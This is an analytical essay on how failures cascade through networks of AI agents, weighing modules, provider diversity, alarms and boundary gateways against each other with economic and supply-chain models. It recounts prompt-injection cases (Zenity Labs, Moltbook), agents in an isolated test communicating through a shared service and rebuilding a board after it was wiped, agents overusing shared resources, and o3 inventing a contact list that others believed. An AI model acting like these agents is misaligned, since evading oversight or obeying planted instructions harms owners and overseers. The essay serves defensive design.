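The table matches each failure among agents with the kind of spread it most resembles. Except for claims and conventions, where there is some evidence, the matches are inferred from how agents work.

| Failure | Closest kind of spread | Effect of links between modules | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog of tasks | Overload | A few relieve it, many spread it | Whether full agents pass tasks on or refuse them |
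| Malicious instruction or corrupted file | One contact | Each link speeds it up | How often agents obey what they read |
| False claim, bad rating or harmful convention | Several contacts, sometimes one | A moderate number may be worst | How many confirmations current agents need |
| Faulty model update | None, because it has a common cause | None at first | How the resulting errors spread afterwards |

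Retries could completely change the advice about how connected agents should be. When an agent with a full queue refuses a task, the task goes back to a customer or another agent, and many agents automatically try again. These repeated requests add load that the sandpile model leaves out, because the model's total load grows only when a new grain lands. Links to agents with spare capacity might then help much more than the model suggests, or the retries might fill that capacity too.

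The best amount of connection is harder to determine for waves of selling. Limits on messages between modules could slow selling by agents that act on one another's advice, but not by agents that sell because prices have fallen.

A failure can also change from one kind to another when agents check information differently. A false invoice needs only one contact to spread if a bookkeeping agent pays whatever is on file, but several if the agent asks for two confirmations. Asking for confirmations should block most isolated errors, but it also makes the agents stricter, and when agents are strict, a moderately modular network can spread a claim further than a mixed one. The confirmations also need to be independent, because three agents that all read the same false invoice provide only one piece of evidence.

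If each link carried only one kind of traffic, a designer could keep a few links open for surplus tasks, almost none for instructions, and either very few or very many for claims. But agents usually hand over tasks as text, so a link used to pass on surplus translation work can also carry a malicious instruction hidden in one of the documents. Limiting messages to fixed forms with numbers and dates would make hiding instructions much harder, but the documents to be translated would still have to be sent as text.

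## Whether firms will choose enough separation on their own

A designer can restrict what passes between agents only if the agents' owners agree. Each firm decides which agents to deploy, which model to run them on and whom they may deal with, and it mostly considers its own costs. Economists have studied whether such choices produce a safe network of suppliers. Their models concern parts and factories and do not include modules, so they apply to separation only indirectly. But they explain when a firm will pay to keep a failure from spreading and when it will leave that to others.

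### A supply chain with an edge

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model goods that need several custom-made inputs, as an aircraft needs engines and navigation systems built for it. A firm has several possible suppliers for each input. Each supply relationship works with probability x, called its strength, and fails if, for example, a shipment is late or the supplier misreads the specification. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce. The same condition applies to its suppliers and to their suppliers, back to firms that use only standard goods.

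Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Let r be the share of firms that can produce. A given supplier delivers with probability xr, because both the supplier and the relationship have to work. Both suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − xr)², so the firm obtains that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)², and both inputs with the square of this. In a very deep chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so r must be the same for both:

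r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

At x = 0.9, about 97% of firms produce. As x falls, r declines slowly at first and then faster, to 79% at x = 27/32, or about 0.844. Just below that, production stops everywhere. To see why, write q for xr. For any r above zero, the equation then becomes

1/x = q(2 − q)²

The right-hand side is largest at q = 2/3, where it equals 32/27. If x is below 27/32, 1/x exceeds this maximum, so r = 0 is the only solution.

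Elliott and colleagues call this edge a precipice. Adding a third supplier for each input would lower it to about x = 0.65, while adding a third input with two suppliers would raise it to about 0.90. The edge exists because firms need several inputs at once. If they needed only one, with two possible suppliers, r would be (2x − 1)/x², which falls continuously to zero at x = 0.5.

### Why firms can settle near the edge

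A planner who set x for everyone would never choose a value near the edge, because a slightly higher x there would greatly increase output. A single firm gains much less by strengthening only its own relationships. The table shows what the equation above gives for an increase of 0.01 in x.

| x before the increase | Share of firms producing | Rise in one firm's chance of producing if it acts alone | Rise if all firms act |
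|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.4% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.90 | 96.6% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.85 | 86.3% | 0.8 points | 3.8 points |

Near the edge, most of the benefit of a firm's spending goes to other firms further down the chain.

In Elliott and colleagues' model, each firm chooses the strength of its relationships, x, and stronger relationships cost more. When suppliers are very reliable, a firm can spend less on its relationships because one of its two suppliers will almost certainly deliver. Competition from the many other working firms also lowers the profit from producing. Firms therefore reduce x towards the edge. There, a tiny further drop in x makes suppliers much less reliable and leaves fewer competitors, so each firm again finds it worthwhile to pay for stronger relationships, and x stops falling.

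Firms end up at the edge over a range of relationship costs, because r can change a lot there while x hardly moves. If relationships cost less than that, firms settle safely above the edge, and if they cost more, firms stop investing and the chain produces nothing. Elliott and colleagues proved this for goods with three or more inputs, and their numerical examples suggest that it holds for two.

Firms also have a reason to invest too much, since a firm that keeps working can take sales from rivals that fail. But in the model, the benefits to customers and later firms, which the investor ignores, always outweigh this. A modest subsidy would raise the share of firms that produce but would not remove the danger, because x would stay at the edge unless the subsidy were large enough to move costs out of the dangerous range entirely.

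A chain near the point of collapse copes well with separate failures. At x = 0.85, 15% of relationships fail, yet 86% of firms produce, because most have a second supplier that works. But a shared shock that lowers every x by one percentage point would make production in a very deep chain collapse. Elliott and colleagues give tighter credit, a backlog in the commercial courts and an epidemic as examples. Each makes any one relationship only slightly more likely to fail, but firms can no longer rely on the second supplier, because its own suppliers have become less reliable too. If firms can no longer make one product, production of everything that depends on it also stops.

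Real supply chains depend on inputs that firms cannot quickly replace. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants led 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down. This supports the model's assumption about inputs, but it is not evidence that real industries are close to the point where a small shock would cause widespread failure.

### Suppliers that fail together

Elliott and colleagues assume that relationships fail independently. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) instead studies suppliers that tend to fail at the same time, as polymer plants in Louisiana and Texas did when Hurricane Laura struck in 2020. In this model, each firm needs one input and chooses how many suppliers to pay for. The firm knows how risky the first producers in the chain are on average and how strongly their failures are correlated, but not whom its suppliers buy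 from.

Suppose a firm buys directly from these first producers. If each fails with probability μ and their failures have a correlation of ρ, a second supplier lowers the firm's risk by

(1 − ρ) × μ(1 − μ)

With μ at 20%, a second supplier raises the firm's chance of producing by 16 percentage points if failures are independent, but by 8 if ρ is 0.5. A firm that earns 100 when it produces would pay 10 for the second supplier in the first case but not in the second. Correlation therefore makes backups less useful and firms less likely to buy them.

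A little correlation between suppliers' failures can lead firms to add suppliers to restore their protection. Beyond some point, more correlation leads them to cut back, and if suppliers always fail together, each firm uses only one. Risk then passes down the chain in full, and a very small rise in average risk or correlation can cause a sudden jump in failures. Near the point where failures jump, a planner would pay for more suppliers than firms do. But Titton also found that firms can pay for too many suppliers when suppliers are cheap and seldom fail, and their failures are highly correlated.

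More information could make the chain less safe. If every firm can see which suppliers are most reliable, they all choose the same ones. Each firm is then usually less likely to fail, and never more likely, but all the firms at the same stage fail together or not at all. Firms that cannot see the differences end up spread across suppliers by chance. The model leaves out prices, and in a real market the best suppliers could raise theirs or run out of capacity, which would push some customers elsewhere.

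### Measuring how much failure a network can take

In *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains*, Papachristou, Rahimian and Azadegan (2023) try to infer a network's safety from its structure. In their model, a product is available if all its inputs are available and at least one of its suppliers works. They define a network's resilience as the highest supplier failure rate at which nearly all products, for example 90%, will almost certainly remain available.

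Suppose a network has R raw materials and F finished goods, no product needs more than I inputs, and no product goes into more than U others. If ε is the share of products that may fail, the network can withstand a failure rate of at least

[ε ÷ (2(I + R)(U + F))]^(1/n)

as long as R, F, I and U stay fixed while the network grows. With ε = 0.1, three finished goods and a value of two for R, I and U, this is 0.25% with one supplier per product, 5% with two and nearly 14% with three. These are guaranteed minimums, and a particular network may withstand more.

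The formula distinguishes two changes that managers may both call diversification. Adding another supplier of the same input raises n and makes the network safer, while adding another required input creates a new point where failure can start. Papachristou and colleagues find that networks with very many raw materials, which they compare to a top hat, become fragile as they grow. Networks shaped like a rolling pin, with few raw materials, few finished goods and limited connections, can remain resilient even if they are very long.

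The evidence for this contrast from real networks is fairly weak. Papachristou and colleagues simulated failures on 34 industrial supply networks and found that networks with more raw materials tended to be less resilient. But the estimated effect implies that doubling the number of raw materials in a network of the same size lowers resilience by only about 2%.

Correlation had a clearer effect. In three small networks with ten suppliers per product, resilience fell steadily as the suppliers' failures became more correlated. Ten suppliers that always fail together protect a product no better than one. Suppliers may also share a weakness several steps up the supply chain. In 2012 an explosion at a German chemical plant stopped production of an ingredient for a nylon used in cars' fuel lines. In Papachristou and colleagues' map of the network around that plant, the failure affects eight of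 eleven products. Having several fuel-line suppliers would have done little to protect a carmaker if they all used that nylon.

### Who gains from a link between agents

Firms that connect their agents presumably have similar incentives. Suppose a retailer lets its purchasing agent deal directly with an unfamiliar wholesaler's agent. The two firms gain £50,000 a year from the link and expect to lose £10,000 a year to bad orders and malicious messages. Failures that spread from the link cost other firms an expected £60,000 a year. The two firms will create the link because they expect to come out £40,000 a year ahead, even though it produces an expected net loss of £20,000 a year once other firms are counted. In general, firms create a link when their gain, b, exceeds their own expected loss, l, but the link is worth having overall only when b > l + e, where e is the expected loss to everyone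 else.

Links can also help outsiders, which makes e negative. When a clinic lets its neighbours use its spare agent, or a shop checks invoices and warns other shops about false ones, the firm pays for something that benefits others. Firms may therefore leave out useful links as well as create harmful ones. The supply-chain models support a claim about who bears the costs, but not that private networks are always too dense. Coupled power grids have a related problem, since the number of links that best protects one grid may not suit its neighbour.

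A firm's choice of model provider affects others too. If a firm that owns one agent in 10,000 leaves the dominant provider, the share of all agents hit by that provider's next failure falls by about 0.01 percentage points, but the firm pays for the whole switch and bears any loss of quality itself. Public rankings of models could strengthen the pull towards one provider, much as full information does in Titton's model. The large lead of one chatbot provider in Saurabh Kohli's market-share figures is consistent with this, though price or habit could also explain it.

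Even a firm that wants its trading partners to use different models may not be able to ensure that they do. Two of them may run their agents on the same model, and as Reid and colleagues point out, the firm cannot find out unless an agreement requires them to disclose it.

Agent economies are probably still far from an edge like the one in the aircraft example, because the edge appears only in long chains and most delegation chains among agents were short in mid-2026. At x = 0.8, which is below the edge, 82% of firms can still produce after three stages of production, 42% after ten and almost none after fifteen.

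Agents may also find it easier than factories to replace a partner. Elliott and colleagues consider firms that can go directly to suppliers known to be working, so that only the purchase itself can fail. With two inputs and two attempts at each, 95% of firms produce at x = 0.84, and there is no edge at any x. An agent that can choose among hundreds of working translation services is in this position. Replacement is harder when an agent needs one partner's records, permissions or data format, and such links may become more common as firms build processes around particular agents.

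### Who can draw a boundary

A firm can impose more separation only where it has authority. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The examples and controls in the table are theirs, and its last two columns apply them to boundaries between agents.

| Tier | Example | Who can draw a boundary | What they cannot control |
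|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One firm's own claims-processing agents | The firm, between any of its agents | The model, if a vendor supplies it |
| Federated governance | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace | Each firm around its own agents, and the members or the operator between firms | The inner workings of other firms' agents |
| Open environments | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet | Each firm, around its own agents only | Links among everyone else's agents |

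Under singular governance, a firm that omits a boundary usually suffers most of the damage, so it has a fairly good incentive to include one. But a firm can move out of singular governance without noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built to deal with people becomes part of a larger network as soon as a customer uses their own agent to contact it.

Under federated governance, a firm whose agents hold back from using a shared resource may lose out, because competitors' agents take more. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Piatti and others in which language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the incentive to take more exists whatever the model, and Reid and colleagues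 conclude that the shared framework has to enforce limits.

Such a framework has two layers, an agreement and shared infrastructure. In the agreement, members accept duties and decide who pays for damage. The infrastructure can enforce quotas, restrict agents to monitored channels, delay transactions and stop trading when too many agents do the same thing at once. An operator could use these tools to divide a marketplace into modules or to separate it in an emergency. Members' agents may still get around these restrictions. The security firm Zenity Labs tricked an agent into opening a new chat connection, through which the agent accepted messages from an attacker's bot.

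In open environments, nobody has the authority to order a shutdown or to set the permeability of the whole network. A firm can give its own agent a narrow task and few tools, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Such standards need registers of identity and reputation, which Reid and colleagues consider still largely immature. Firms that connect their agents to this environment have to expect attacks. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts.

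The tiers describe authority over agents and their links, but the four designs also differ in what can be done about shared models. A firm can use a second model for some of its own agents, and a marketplace can require its members to disclose which models they use. In open environments, according to Reid and colleagues, no firm that deploys agents can observe how many others depend on the same model. This common cause of failure is therefore hardest to remove in open environments, where the contagion that follows is also least likely to be contained.

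### Whether contracts, insurance and reputation are enough

People who trust private arrangements can point out that firms already limit their agents without needing a rule about agent networks. Firms keep their agents apart and give public-facing agents narrow duties, partly to protect their reputations. According to Reid and colleagues, risk assessors also kept many of the more flexible agents out of use because they could not predict what those agents would do.

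Firms have also set up limited links by agreement. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, thirteen banks got better at detecting fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks recognise when an agent is buying something on a cardholder's behalf. A bank that can tell agents from people could set a separate limit on agents' card payments, for which agents have no easy substitute.

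This is reasonable evidence that firms protect themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether they protect others. Firms kept their agents apart while they were still unsure how connecting them would be useful, and Reid and colleagues expect links between business functions to bring efficiency gains later. Start-ups accept more risk, and private users don't need anyone's approval.

Contracts could make firms count the harm they cause. If the retailer and the wholesaler had to pay the £60,000 that their link costs others, they would not create it. Firms could also pay their suppliers to keep backups, and in Titton's model the firms further down the chain would be willing to. One obstacle is that the paying firms cannot easily check what they have paid for. Elliott and colleagues describe how New York clothing makers protected their supplies by visiting suppliers and questioning odd instructions.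 An outsider can hardly observe such efforts, let alone enforce them in court.

Agents may have an advantage here, because software can log every message and prove some facts, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing anything else. But each firm normally keeps its own log, and unless the firms can combine their logs, a victim four steps away from the error will not know whom to sue. A contract also binds only those who sign it, and a patient whose appointment an agent moved to the wrong day has probably signed nothing with the firm where the error began.

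An insurer that covers many connected firms would pay for much of a cascade, so it has a reason to charge more for dangerous links. But insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing £100,000. It will pay an average of £1 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, its annual payout will exceed £2 million less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one shared model, it will pay nothing in most years and £100 million about once in a century. It would then have to hold far more capital, charge extra to firms that use the model, or exclude such losses. An extra charge would give firms a reason to choose another model, but an exclusion would leave victims to bear the loss.

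Reputation works only if an agent keeps the same identity, since one that cheats can otherwise return under a new name. Reputation also gives firms a reason to hide their failures. Reid and colleagues found that data on agent failures are scarce and expect concern for reputation to keep them scarce. If Titton's result carries over, a reliable public score could lead everyone to choose the same few agents. Each customer would then be safer most of the time, but all of them would fail together when those agents failed.

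Private arrangements should therefore work best inside one firm, and reasonably well among a few firms that know one another and can compare records. In a large marketplace, much depends on the operator, which can set terms for every member and loses business if the market fails. But its interests differ from the public's. If it charges a fee on each sale, every boundary reduces its income on ordinary days, and part of the damage from a cascade falls on people who have never used the marketplace.

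## One agent marketplace under the four designs

In this example, 10,000 agents buy and sell services for their owners in one marketplace. The operator loses fees at every boundary, so it will want to know how much loss the boundaries prevent. The sizes, rates and probabilities are illustrative, so the results help to compare the four designs but do not predict losses in a real market.

The marketplace faces contagious failures, like the false invoice, and common-cause failures, like the update that misread dates. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction by listing cascading failures and "monoculture collapse" separately.

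### Agents lost in each failure

Suppose the operator divides N agents into m equal modules. A contagious failure disables every agent in the module where it starts, and each other module with probability q. The expected loss is

N/m + (N − N/m) × q

With 20 modules and q = 0.05, the first module loses 500 agents and the others lose 475 on average, which makes 975.

If k providers each supply an equal share of the agents, a common-cause failure disables one provider's agents, and those of each other provider with probability t. The expected loss is then

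N × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × t]

With four providers and t = 0.5, this is 2,500 + 3,750 = 6,250. The last two columns of the table show the total losses for a year, counting an agent each time it fails.

| Design | One contagious failure | One common-cause failure | Year with four contagious, one common-cause | Year with one contagious, four common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market, one provider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
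| 20 modules, one provider | 975 | 10,000 | 13,900 | 40,975 |
| Open market, four providers | 10,000 | 6,250 | 46,250 | 35,000 |
| 20 modules, four providers | 975 | 6,250 | 10,150 | 25,975 |

Modules do much better than provider diversity in a year with a contagious failure and worse in a year with a common-cause failure. They save 9,025 agents per contagious failure, while diversity saves 3,750 per common-cause failure. Diversity therefore saves more agents overall only if common-cause failures are more than about 2.4 times as frequent as contagious ones.

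Outcomes vary widely around these averages. In 38% of cases, a contagious failure stays in its first module and stops only 500 agents. With four providers, a common-cause failure still stops all 10,000 agents one time in eight.

The comparison assumes that a contagious failure spreads just as easily among different models as among identical ones, which may be unfair to diversity. A case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, gives this assumption some support. Reid and colleagues recount how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts there in 2025. A Claude model then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Even if different models stopped half of the contagion, an open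 market with four providers would lose 6,250 agents in every failure and 31,250 in the first kind of year, still more than twice as many as with modules.

### The break-even alarm time

An operator could instead leave the market open and split it into separate parts only when an alarm sounds, much as grid operators do with islanding. If a failure starts with one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every two minutes, it has reached 2^(T/2) agents after T minutes.

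| Time until the market separates | Agents affected | Compared with permanent modules (975) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 256 | Better |
| 20 minutes | 1,024 | Slightly worse |
| 24 minutes | 4,096 | Much worse |

The exact break-even time is 2 × log₂ 975, or 19.9 minutes. This includes the time people need to decide and to close the links, so if that takes five minutes, the alarm has to sound within 15. The failure reaches the whole market in under 27 minutes. If it doubled every ten seconds instead of every two minutes, the operator would have 99 seconds to match the modules.

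A fast alarm also has to be reliable. If it separates the market after ten minutes, the failure reaches only 32 agents. But if it misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure spreads to the whole market, the average loss is 1,029 agents, which is slightly worse than with permanent modules. A common-cause failure still takes down all 10,000 agents.

Closing every link would also stop much healthy trade. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower cuts on a smart-home service. A planner gave an assistant a schedule with one corrupted entry, and the assistant sent wrong commands to a lamp. Another agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. In one version of the test, the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users.

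Without a response to this alarm, 13 more wrong lamp commands went through. Blocking the schedule at its source did not prevent any of them, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy agent's work. The researchers' system records what each agent has read and blocks only the actions the error could have influenced. It blocked all the wrong lamp commands and let through all ten of the healthy agent's commands. Its stricter setting paused the assistant, while a looser one let the assistant keep using the corrupted schedule to answer questions.

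In seven other workflows, when an alarm came late, the fault had typically already reached about half of the tasks it would eventually affect. Selective cuts can therefore limit the disruption from separating a market, but they do not make up for slow detection. They also require a record of every exchange. A marketplace operator can log trades, but it cannot see the files that a firm's agents share privately.

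### The price of the walls

Permanent modules reduce output even when nothing fails. If 30% of trade crosses the boundaries, and checks, delays and refused deals take away 10% of its value, output falls by

0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

This is equivalent to the work of 300 agents every day, or 109,500 days of one agent's work in a year.

In the year with four contagious failures and one common-cause failure, modules save 36,100 agents from failing. Dividing 109,500 by 36,100 gives about three, so modules prevent more lost work than they cause if a failed agent would otherwise be out of work for more than about three days. With one contagious and four common-cause failures, they save only 9,025 agents, and the threshold rises to about twelve days.

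Fast repair is therefore the best argument for dense connection in this example. If shared reserves can get every agent working again within a day, the open market produces more over the year despite losing far more agents. The argument is weaker if failed agents also do damage. If each one makes false payments worth a week of its output before anyone stops it, the walls are worth having in the first kind of year even if repairs take an hour.

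The marketplace would lose less output if the operator put agents that often trade with each other in the same module. If it assigned agents to the 20 modules at random, about 95% of trade would cross a boundary, and the same checks would reduce output by 9.5%.

Emergency separation avoids this daily loss, but its false alarms interrupt work. If each one stops all work for half a day, about 22 a year would cause as much loss as the walls.

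A mixture of providers may also reduce output. Suppose the models from three of the four providers get 1% less work done. The market then loses the equivalent of 75 agents' work each day. With four common-cause failures a year, the mixture prevents 15,000 agent failures a year, and this preserves more work than is lost if outages last about two days or more. With only one such failure a year, outages would have to last more than a week.

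### What may cross a boundary

How much performance the walls sacrifice and the value of q both depend on what the operator lets through. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes nested sub-markets with firewalls between them. For example, an agent in a sub-market for running code would have to send any request to an agent in a data sub-market through a slow, monitored gateway. In the marketplace here, such a gateway could use the following rules.

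| Traffic | Rule at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Orders and payments | Allow in a fixed form, from agents with a verified owner, up to a spending limit |
| Surplus tasks | Allow up to an hourly quota |
| Documents | Allow after screening, and treat the contents only as data |
| Warnings and corrections | Allow in a fixed form, with a reference to the original evidence |
| New software, instructions and access rights | Block unless a person approves |

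The operator first has to know whose agent is asking. Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents with an unforgeable identity tied to a legally identified owner. Mastercard's Agent Pay already does part of this for card payments, and Visa and Stripe launched similar infrastructure at about the same time, according to Reid and colleagues.

Fixed forms can prevent honest mistakes as well as make malicious instructions harder to hide. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent to send a contractor to a conference in Sydney. The free-text request does not mention the departure city, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the agent would find the departure field empty and ask. But a form cannot ensure that agents interpret its terms the same way. One agent may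 take "deadline" to mean the day of dispatch and another the day of delivery, so the operator has to define such terms for everyone.

Documents still have to cross as text. One precaution is to remove hidden text and pass the rest through an agent that can only rewrite it. If a malicious instruction takes over that agent, the agent still cannot make a payment or call another service. Some instructions may survive the rewriting, so the receiving agent should also have only the permissions its task requires.

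Spending limits are already in commercial use. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, although the suppliers are still represented by people. If each agent in the marketplace may spend at most $100 a day outside its module, a module of 500 misled agents can send out no more than $50,000 a day.

A limit must also be up to date. Reid and colleagues describe an agent authorized to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. While it negotiates over several days, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The gateway should therefore check the limit again just before payment, and a clearance period would give the owner time to cancel.

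An agent should not be the one to enforce its own limit, because a malicious message could persuade it to make an exception. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that financial firms have pre-trade limits and kill switches outside the model, but it found no description of such controls in the academic trading schemes it reviewed.

People can approve only a small part of the traffic. If each agent makes ten deals a day and 30% of them cross a boundary, the gateway handles 30,000 deals a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so checking all of them would take 125 reviewers. If automatic rules referred only 1% to people, two reviewers would be enough. The operator could also tighten the rules in steps when something looks wrong, since a false alarm that only slows trade does much less harm than one that stops it. Tomašev and colleagues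 suggest starting with higher fees or slower access for particular agents or sub-markets, and pausing all non-essential activity only as a last resort.

Strict limits make agents less useful, but they can also justify giving agents more freedom within those limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which can work without asking for approval because it runs inside a sandbox that limits the damage. Similarly, an operator with a well-guarded boundary could relax some checks inside the modules and recover part of the 3%.

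### The assumptions that matter most

The expected loss is 975 agents if only the first module passes the failure on. If every failed module can do so, each one infects 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 others on average at the start. This is uncomfortably close to one, the threshold above which Nagaraj and Lee show that a cascade can take over a large share of a large network instead of dying out. At 0.95, the expected loss roughly doubles, to about 2,000 agents. The break-even alarm time rises only from 20 to 22 minutes, because the failure doubles in size so quickly.

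Cascades would do far more harm if the boundaries between modules were slightly leakier. At q = 0.10, each failed module would infect an average of 1.9 others, and a cascade that took hold would reach about 77% of modules, according to Nagaraj and Lee's formula for large networks. Dividing the market into 40 smaller modules would not help if q stayed at 0.05 for every pair, because each failed module would infect 1.95 others. Smaller modules are safer only if the links between each pair are also fewer or better guarded.

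Modules also protect less against an attacker who starts in several places. If a failure begins in five modules at once, those modules lose 2,500 agents, and each of the other 15 has a 23% chance of infection even if only the first five pass the failure on. The expected loss is then about 4,200 agents.

The walls may also leave one channel open. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, each failed agent infects 0.8 others through technical links and persuades 0.4 others to take the same harmful action. The cascade would die out with either channel alone, but the total of 1.2 is enough to sustain it. An operator who filters software but lets agents send one another free text has closed only the first channel. Shared services can open others. According to OpenAI, agents in an isolated test environment began communicating through an internal service they shared. Zhan and colleagues add that wiping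 this service did not end the communication, because newly started agents built another message board within two days.

The result for provider diversity depends mostly on t. With faulty updates, t should be close to zero and the loss close to 2,500 agents. Diversity would then beat modules if common-cause failures were more than 1.2 times as frequent as contagious ones. With errors of judgement that most models share, t could be well above 0.5. Neither formula covers a wave of selling, where varying the agents' rules would probably help more than walls or extra providers.

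Nobody has measured q or t in a market of this size. The spread rates in *From Spark to Fire* come from groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that the effect of network shape depends on the model. With Qwen3-VL, harmful outcomes were most common when agents were connected through a hub (37%, against 20–21% in a chain or a full mesh). With Llama 70B, they were most common in the mesh, and with GPT-5.4 they stayed at or below 3% in every arrangement. An estimate of q made with one model could therefore be wrong for another.

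An operator could at least estimate q directly. *From Spark to Fire* traced the spread with a random codeword unrelated to the task. The operator could plant one in a module, count how many other modules pick it up within a day, and repeat the test from different modules. A harmless codeword may not spread as readily as a malicious instruction designed to be passed on, so the estimate would probably be too low.
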